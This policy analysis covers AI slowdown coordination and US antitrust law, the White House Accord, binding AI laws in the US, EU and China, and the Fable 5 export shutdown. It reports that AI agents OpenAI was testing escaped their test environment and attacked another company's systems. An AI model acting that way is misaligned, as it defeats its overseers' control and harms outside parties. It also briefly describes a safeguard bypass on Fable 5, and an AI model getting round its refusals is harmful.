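Antitrust law always allows a company to slow down by its own decision, so it did not prevent Anthropic from keeping the pledge to pause that it dropped in February 2026. The replacement policy ties any delay partly to what competitors are doing. Applying it requires Anthropic to know a good deal about its rivals, which makes some form of coordination more attractive.

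In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company's systems. Amodei cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. In that essay, Amodei argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

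1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Antitrust law is mainly a problem for the second step. According to Holland & Knight, coordination could cover the computing power companies use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, and their use of AI to improve AI. Companies might also agree that a model with a certain ability, such as attacking software unaided, must pass set tests before anyone develops it further.

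Amodei saw the difficulty and wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI backed pacing the same day and promised to adopt embedded evaluators, but he did not think OpenAI had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

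So the three men had not clearly agreed on the same thing. Withholding a finished model from customers does not stop a company from using it to build the next one, which was the danger Amodei stressed most.

Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. His predecessor Lina Khan said that existing law covered dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concrete concern, and his department was considering new guidance. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also feared that a waiver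 would strengthen the largest firms.

The request also seems to have grown well beyond a waiver for conversations. Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Those talks appear to have been about cooperation on safety, not a slower pace, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The article also mentions a Senate proposal to protect the sharing of information about serious AI threats.

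### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. Their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*) is almost exactly what the Supreme Court told the engineers.

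The subscribers do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, and they do not claim that AI is safe, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies governed its safety.

The subscribers' difficulty is proving that an agreement exists. Similar behavior by rivals violates the Sherman Act only if they agreed to it, and since a 2007 ruling about telephone companies, a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. The subscribers based their complaint on public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They rely mainly on statements from 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei, according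 to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a deal, particularly when Musk doubted that research would slow. Each company also had its own reasons to be more careful after the July incident. The weeks of private talks that Lehane described could help the subscribers more if documents from the talks show that the companies discussed speed. The subscribers would still have to show that a slower pace had cost them money. If a court put the loss at $1 a month for each of 10 million subscribers, a year's damages would be $120 million, or $360 million after tripling. Any one of the companies could have to pay the whole sum.

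The case has not yet tested any of this. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the joint case and go to arbitration.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

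The accord asks each company that trains or deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording at length.

| Layer | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack other systems |
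| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems |
| External auditor | Have an independent body make the same checks |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the reports |

None of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race. The accord also has no legal force. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump called it "morally binding", but the text uses the word "should" and adds only that "it may make sense to codify" these measures later.

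The wording carries little antitrust risk because it makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely", so a signatory can comply whatever the others do. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out standards. Such meetings are usually lawful, but the president's signature would not protect the companies if they discussed release dates, just as officials' approval did not protect the oil companies.

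The newsletter AI Central complained that the accord set no deadlines, added nothing to what frontier laboratories already did, and let six companies draft rules that could later burden smaller rivals. The first complaint is out of date, because on 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). For now, a company that misses a deadline faces only embarrassment. The need for deadlines suggests that some signatories did not yet have every layer, which weakens the second complaint. The concern about smaller rivals will matter if Congress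 copies the four layers into law without an exemption based on size or danger.

### Exemption, guidance or existing law

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether companies need special protection to coordinate a slower rollout of AI. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber published selected anonymous comments with no count, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how many lawyers hold each view.

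Supporters of an exemption say that only Congress can remove the risk. The 1978 ruling strengthens their view, because the court told industries with a safety argument to take it to Congress. One respondent thought that explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid "a slippery slope".

Opponents worry that companies would misuse an exemption. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In the 1980s, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao call the AI companies' request "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

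Those who favour guidance can point to a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. The agencies could issue a similar statement for AI, or tell a company by letter whether they would object to a specific plan it has described. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to change. But the 2014 statement covered attack signatures and defences, not output or strategy, so it is little help in judging agreements about the pace of development. Guidance also binds only the agencies, so subscribers can sue even if the agencies have no objection.

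Others think existing law is enough. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, likewise says the law does not prohibit genuine safety work. A federal statute also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to registered joint research ventures and limits damages to the actual loss, although Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection.

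The lawyers disagree less than the labels suggest, because they are often talking about different kinds of cooperation.

| What the companies do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Each slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
| They jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Lawful |
| They share technical warnings about threats and faulty models | Low risk |
| They pay for joint safety research but set their own timetables | Low to moderate risk |
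| They agree on release dates, computing power or speed | High risk, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each obeys a speed limit set by federal law | Lawful |

### What a waiver could not do

The kinds of cooperation that are already legally safe could make AI development less dangerous, but none of them stops a company from speeding up. An agreement that did so would carry the most legal risk. A waiver would remove the fear of lawsuits and also make such an agreement enforceable. Courts refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so without a waiver the companies could not rely on a pact that penalized cheating. With one, they could write penalties into the pact and give inspectors the right to check compliance.

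Even with an American waiver, every company would still have to sign. In an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, players often refused a profitable pact that left out one member of their group. The waiver also would not protect the companies in Europe, where the EU treaty expressly bars competitors from agreeing to limit technical development.

A pact would also let the companies choose the speed. They would have no reason to consider harm to outsiders, and the diesel engineers' case shows how easily technical talks can settle on doing the legal minimum. Officials could supervise the pact to prevent this, but they would need most of a regulator's knowledge and access, so Congress would lose little by setting the limit itself. A statute would also bind the companies that refused to sign. Amodei moved in this direction between his two essays. In September he wanted permission for companies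 to talk, and by the end of November he was asking for legislation with speed limits.

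## Binding AI law in force by December 2026

At the end of November, Amodei was asking for a statute with speed limits. No AI law in force in the United States, the European Union or China contains speed limits. The laws that bind developers mostly apply when a model reaches customers, or require companies to report what they are doing.

| Law | Who must comply | Type of rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
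| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies offering models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Testing and reporting, with a power to withdraw models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Anyone selling or using the systems | Limit on sale and use | 7% of worldwide revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher |
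| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Reporting | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies | Reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI measures | Services open to the public in China | Limit on release | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

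### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to document how they built it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". The company must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

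The notice is due within two weeks of the company learning that it will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. Otherwise the Act mostly does not apply before a model goes on the market, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development up to that point. Under the preamble, a model used purely for internal processes generally does not count as being on the market. A developer could therefore probably use a powerful model to help build its successor without triggering most of these duties.

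On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the company if it refuses. A fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about eleven days' sales.

The EU AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They cover practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work. They limit the sale and use of AI systems but do not restrict how capable a model may become.

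In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Most were due to apply from August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules were postponed from August 2027 to August 2028. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

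### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use internally.

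Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework, and a voluntary promise is enforceable only while the company keeps it in the text. In February 2026, after the law had taken effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law allows such changes if the company publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine for one violation equals about 18 hours of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million.

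New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended Act drops the ban on release and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

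Anthropic supported both laws and a similar one in Illinois. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he first wanted only transparency, because lawmakers could not yet tell what form the dangers would take. He thought rules written too early would have created paperwork and missed the real risks.

### China

China controls release more directly. Its 2023 measures require public AI services to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign.

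Like the EU Act, the 2023 measures leave a developer largely free to train a model and use it internally.

### How the United States switched off two models

The strongest American intervention relied on none of these laws and began with an executive order that promised not to create a licensing system. President Trump planned to sign it on 21 May 2026 but postponed the ceremony over concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The rejected draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted a 14-day limit, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

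The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a voluntary arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

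Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreign nationals inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

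The government acted after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow and says it consisted of asking the model to read certain code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

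Officials blamed the company's conduct. According to the Atlantic Council, one told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and used export controls only as "a last resort". Another spoke of Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. A breakdown in trust would explain why only Anthropic received a letter, but so would political hostility, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

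The legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power over emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. That rule names countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators think it lacks that power.

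A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The department relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and releases. The department then withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions under the terms Anthropic had accepted. Anthropic also agreed to look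 for security risks, coordinate with officials on future models and report malicious activity.

This episode shows that a government can stop a leading AI product within hours when the company has customers, offices and staff in its territory. It is weak evidence about whether a common rule would hold, because the letter bound only one company and its rivals kept selling. The letter also came closer to limiting development than the other rules in force, because for two weeks Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best models without a licence.

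### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. The company said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the launch covered about 20 customers, and the government had to approve each one. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

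The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this only in part. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, so the talks began before the Commerce letter. But OpenAI had not expected such tight restrictions, and a company that refused would have known that the government had just used a stronger tool.

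On 4 August officials presented the framework that the June order called for, and the leading AI companies agreed to it, but the administration has refused to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together some of its terms from reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a risk to national security, but defines neither phrase clearly. During a review of up to 30 days, the company's own employees would have only limited access to the model. This would briefly restrict internal use, which most AI laws ignore, but companies join voluntarily.

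Smaller firms complain that they can't tell whether the rules apply to them. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. They may benefit from avoiding government review, or they may lose customers who prefer a reviewed model. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry the US government most.

In September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. In a letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". By mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether a participating company could share a model with foreign governments, according to *The Many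 Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published cyberattack test could help attackers and let developers train models to pass it. But a legal limit can help competitors coordinate only if they know where it is. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a measure of computing power or capability, so developers would at least know when to expect a review.

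### What the proposals would forbid

By early December, Congress had passed none of the main proposals to limit frontier models. The proposals differ most in whether they would stop a company from building a model or only from releasing it.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan, June 2026 | Releasing a model that fails tests in four areas of danger | Government, using independent test results |
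| FRONTIER Act, June 2026 | Any development, release or internal use that the government suspends in an emergency | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Running AI systems without the ability to shut them down | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned | Models that can improve themselves, until safeguards exist | Criminal courts, for some violations |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Developing or releasing superintelligent AI, permanently, and advanced AI until a regulator is ready | A new federal regulator and the courts |

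Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that models above a computing threshold pass independent tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if it found an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, a reasonable concern given the Commerce letter that month. He thought stricter measures might become necessary but did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". Less than six months later, he asked for a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one.

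The FRONTIER Act would require audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. It would forbid nothing in advance, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend even a model's development or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring explain. Because the risk must be imminent, the company may already have trained the model and started using it by the time officials can show that a disaster is close.

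In November the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill without the agreement of her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Sanders and Casar propose a much broader ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. AI that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the government would also count. A company that broke the ban would face forced dissolution, and its leaders up to 20 years in prison, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence*.

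These penalties, unlike California's, are large enough to influence any firm's decisions. The definition is weaker because a model that merely "matches" people at many tasks may already exist, so prosecutors would have to decide which companies' models met it. Foreign developers could continue their work, though the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

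### Attempts to override state law

The federal government has tried to remove state limits on AI. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed his advisers to seek a single national framework from Congress, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). He also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do so.

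In March 2026 the White House (2026) proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI development and create no new federal body to regulate it. Developers would have faced few binding state or federal rules. States would have kept their general laws on fraud and child protection, and control over where companies put data centres.

The new version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would reportedly override only state laws weaker than itself. A single weak standard gives every company the same duties but stops states from adding stricter ones, while a federal minimum lets California or New York go further. Members of Congress still disagreed in December about which approach to take, according to AP. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, four too few to pass most bills without Republican votes.

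### Constitutional challenges to a development ban

A company that sued to stop a ban would probably argue first that it violates freedom of speech. Courts have treated computer code as speech when people use it to communicate ideas. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein successfully challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, predict that courts would protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights. Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that a model learns in training, and people do not use them to exchange ideas. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either question, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear.

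The form of the limit would affect its chances in court. A licensing system would need clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A rule aimed at what software does, rather than what it expresses, would have to satisfy only a moderate test. Courts have upheld several such rules, including one on software that helps people make untraceable guns.

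A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend. The government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm, the test under which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but a newspaper published similar material and the government dropped the case. Tests had already shown what a hydrogen bomb could do, while the evidence that future AI could cause a catastrophe is less direct.

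Mark and Scher think that if AI development counts as speech, an outright moratorium on it would come close to this kind of restraint. The Sanders and Casar ban is therefore at more risk than the FRONTIER Act. A cap on computing power might be safer than either, since it would apply whatever the model was for. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting advanced AI, so his and Mark's confidence that approval rules can survive should be treated with some caution.

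Due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property, is a smaller obstacle. Courts give legislatures wide freedom to regulate economic activity, and no court has recognised a right to invent. But a company that already holds a licence would usually be entitled to a hearing before losing it, though officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, as when they seize spoiled food. A ban with prison sentences would have to define the crime clearly enough for people to know how to obey it, and the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" might be too vague.

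The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes, and courts sometimes apply this rule to a regulation that destroys a property's value. An article in Lawfare argues that this could be a significant barrier to AI regulation, though it is unclear how far the rule covers intellectual property. Older rulings favour the government. In 1887 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a Kansas brewer whose brewery had lost most of its value under prohibition, and in 1979 it upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that people already owned. A company would have a stronger claim against a law that forced it to delete a finished model than against a limit on future training, which would leave it with its existing models and with chips it could use or sell for other work.

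Agencies also need clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, and they work slowly. Mark and Scher say that approval for a new federal reporting form can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days, including the budget office's 60-day review. A developer might release a new generation of models in that time, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure.

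### What consumer law already allows

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against AI companies without a new statute, because federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Advertising false safety claims is deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

The FTC has opened several inquiries on this basis and under its power to demand information. In 2023 it began investigating whether OpenAI had harmed people through false statements or poor data security. In January 2024 it asked Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. These inquiries can lead to cases, but they don't themselves limit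 what the companies can develop or sell.

The FTC can impose strong remedies. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. Both orders followed harm to identifiable consumers. A dangerous model that a company keeps in its own laboratory has no customers, so consumer law would rarely reach it. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, only for breaking a later order or a specific rule.

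In December 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission cancelled its order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It said the original complaint had been legally inadequate and the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation.

### Whether competition weakened the laws

Governments have loosened several of these texts, and officials often mentioned innovation or competitiveness when they did. The changes also have other explanations.

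| Change | Reason officials gave | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| China, April to July 2023: the final measures exempt non-public research and drop a three-month deadline for retraining faulty models | Balancing innovation and security | The draft demanded accuracy that no company could guarantee |
| California, September 2024: governor vetoes SB 1047, which restricted the release of dangerous models | A threshold based on size missed smaller dangerous models, and the state had to protect innovation | Opposition from large developers and investors |
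| United States, January 2025: Trump revokes a 2023 order that made developers report safety tests | Removing barriers to innovation | A new president had promised to repeal his predecessor's order |
| New York, December 2025: ban on releasing dangerous models removed | Matching California's law | Lobbying, and the threat of a federal override |
| European Union, 2026: high-risk rules postponed by 12 to 16 months | Technical standards were not ready, and companies needed simpler rules | Pressure from the industry and the United States |
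| United States, May to June 2026: review period cut from 90 to 30 days | Protecting American competitiveness | Industry lobbying |

The cut in the American review period is the clearest case of competition weakening a proposal. The two versions are less than two weeks apart, the main change was a single number, and the White House gave competitiveness as its reason for the delay. Even here, officials may have been repeating an argument that companies had given them. Both versions were voluntary.

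New York is the weakest case. Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California, which would reduce the differences between competing states' rules without necessarily weakening them. But the common standard was the weaker of the two states' versions, and California had adopted it after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Competition may therefore have influenced New York's law indirectly.

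The European delay happened because companies could not follow unfinished technical standards. If competition over frontier models had been the main reason, the EU would likely have postponed the duties on those models, but it left them in place.

The evidence mostly concerns rivalry between governments and does not show that competition between firms weakened a rule in the way the race models describe. Some firms had asked for binding rules, and the companies that wanted a shorter review may simply have wanted to sell their products sooner.

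Competition did not stop the Commerce Department from acting in June, though the same administration had scrapped an earlier AI export rule in May 2025 because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, France's president warned that if the United States could turn off the switch overnight, it would damage American AI companies too, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Officials accepted that risk for 19 days because they thought they faced a specific and immediate danger. They have not accepted it for a lasting rule against dangers that are still uncertain, and the White House Accord they negotiated in September is voluntary.
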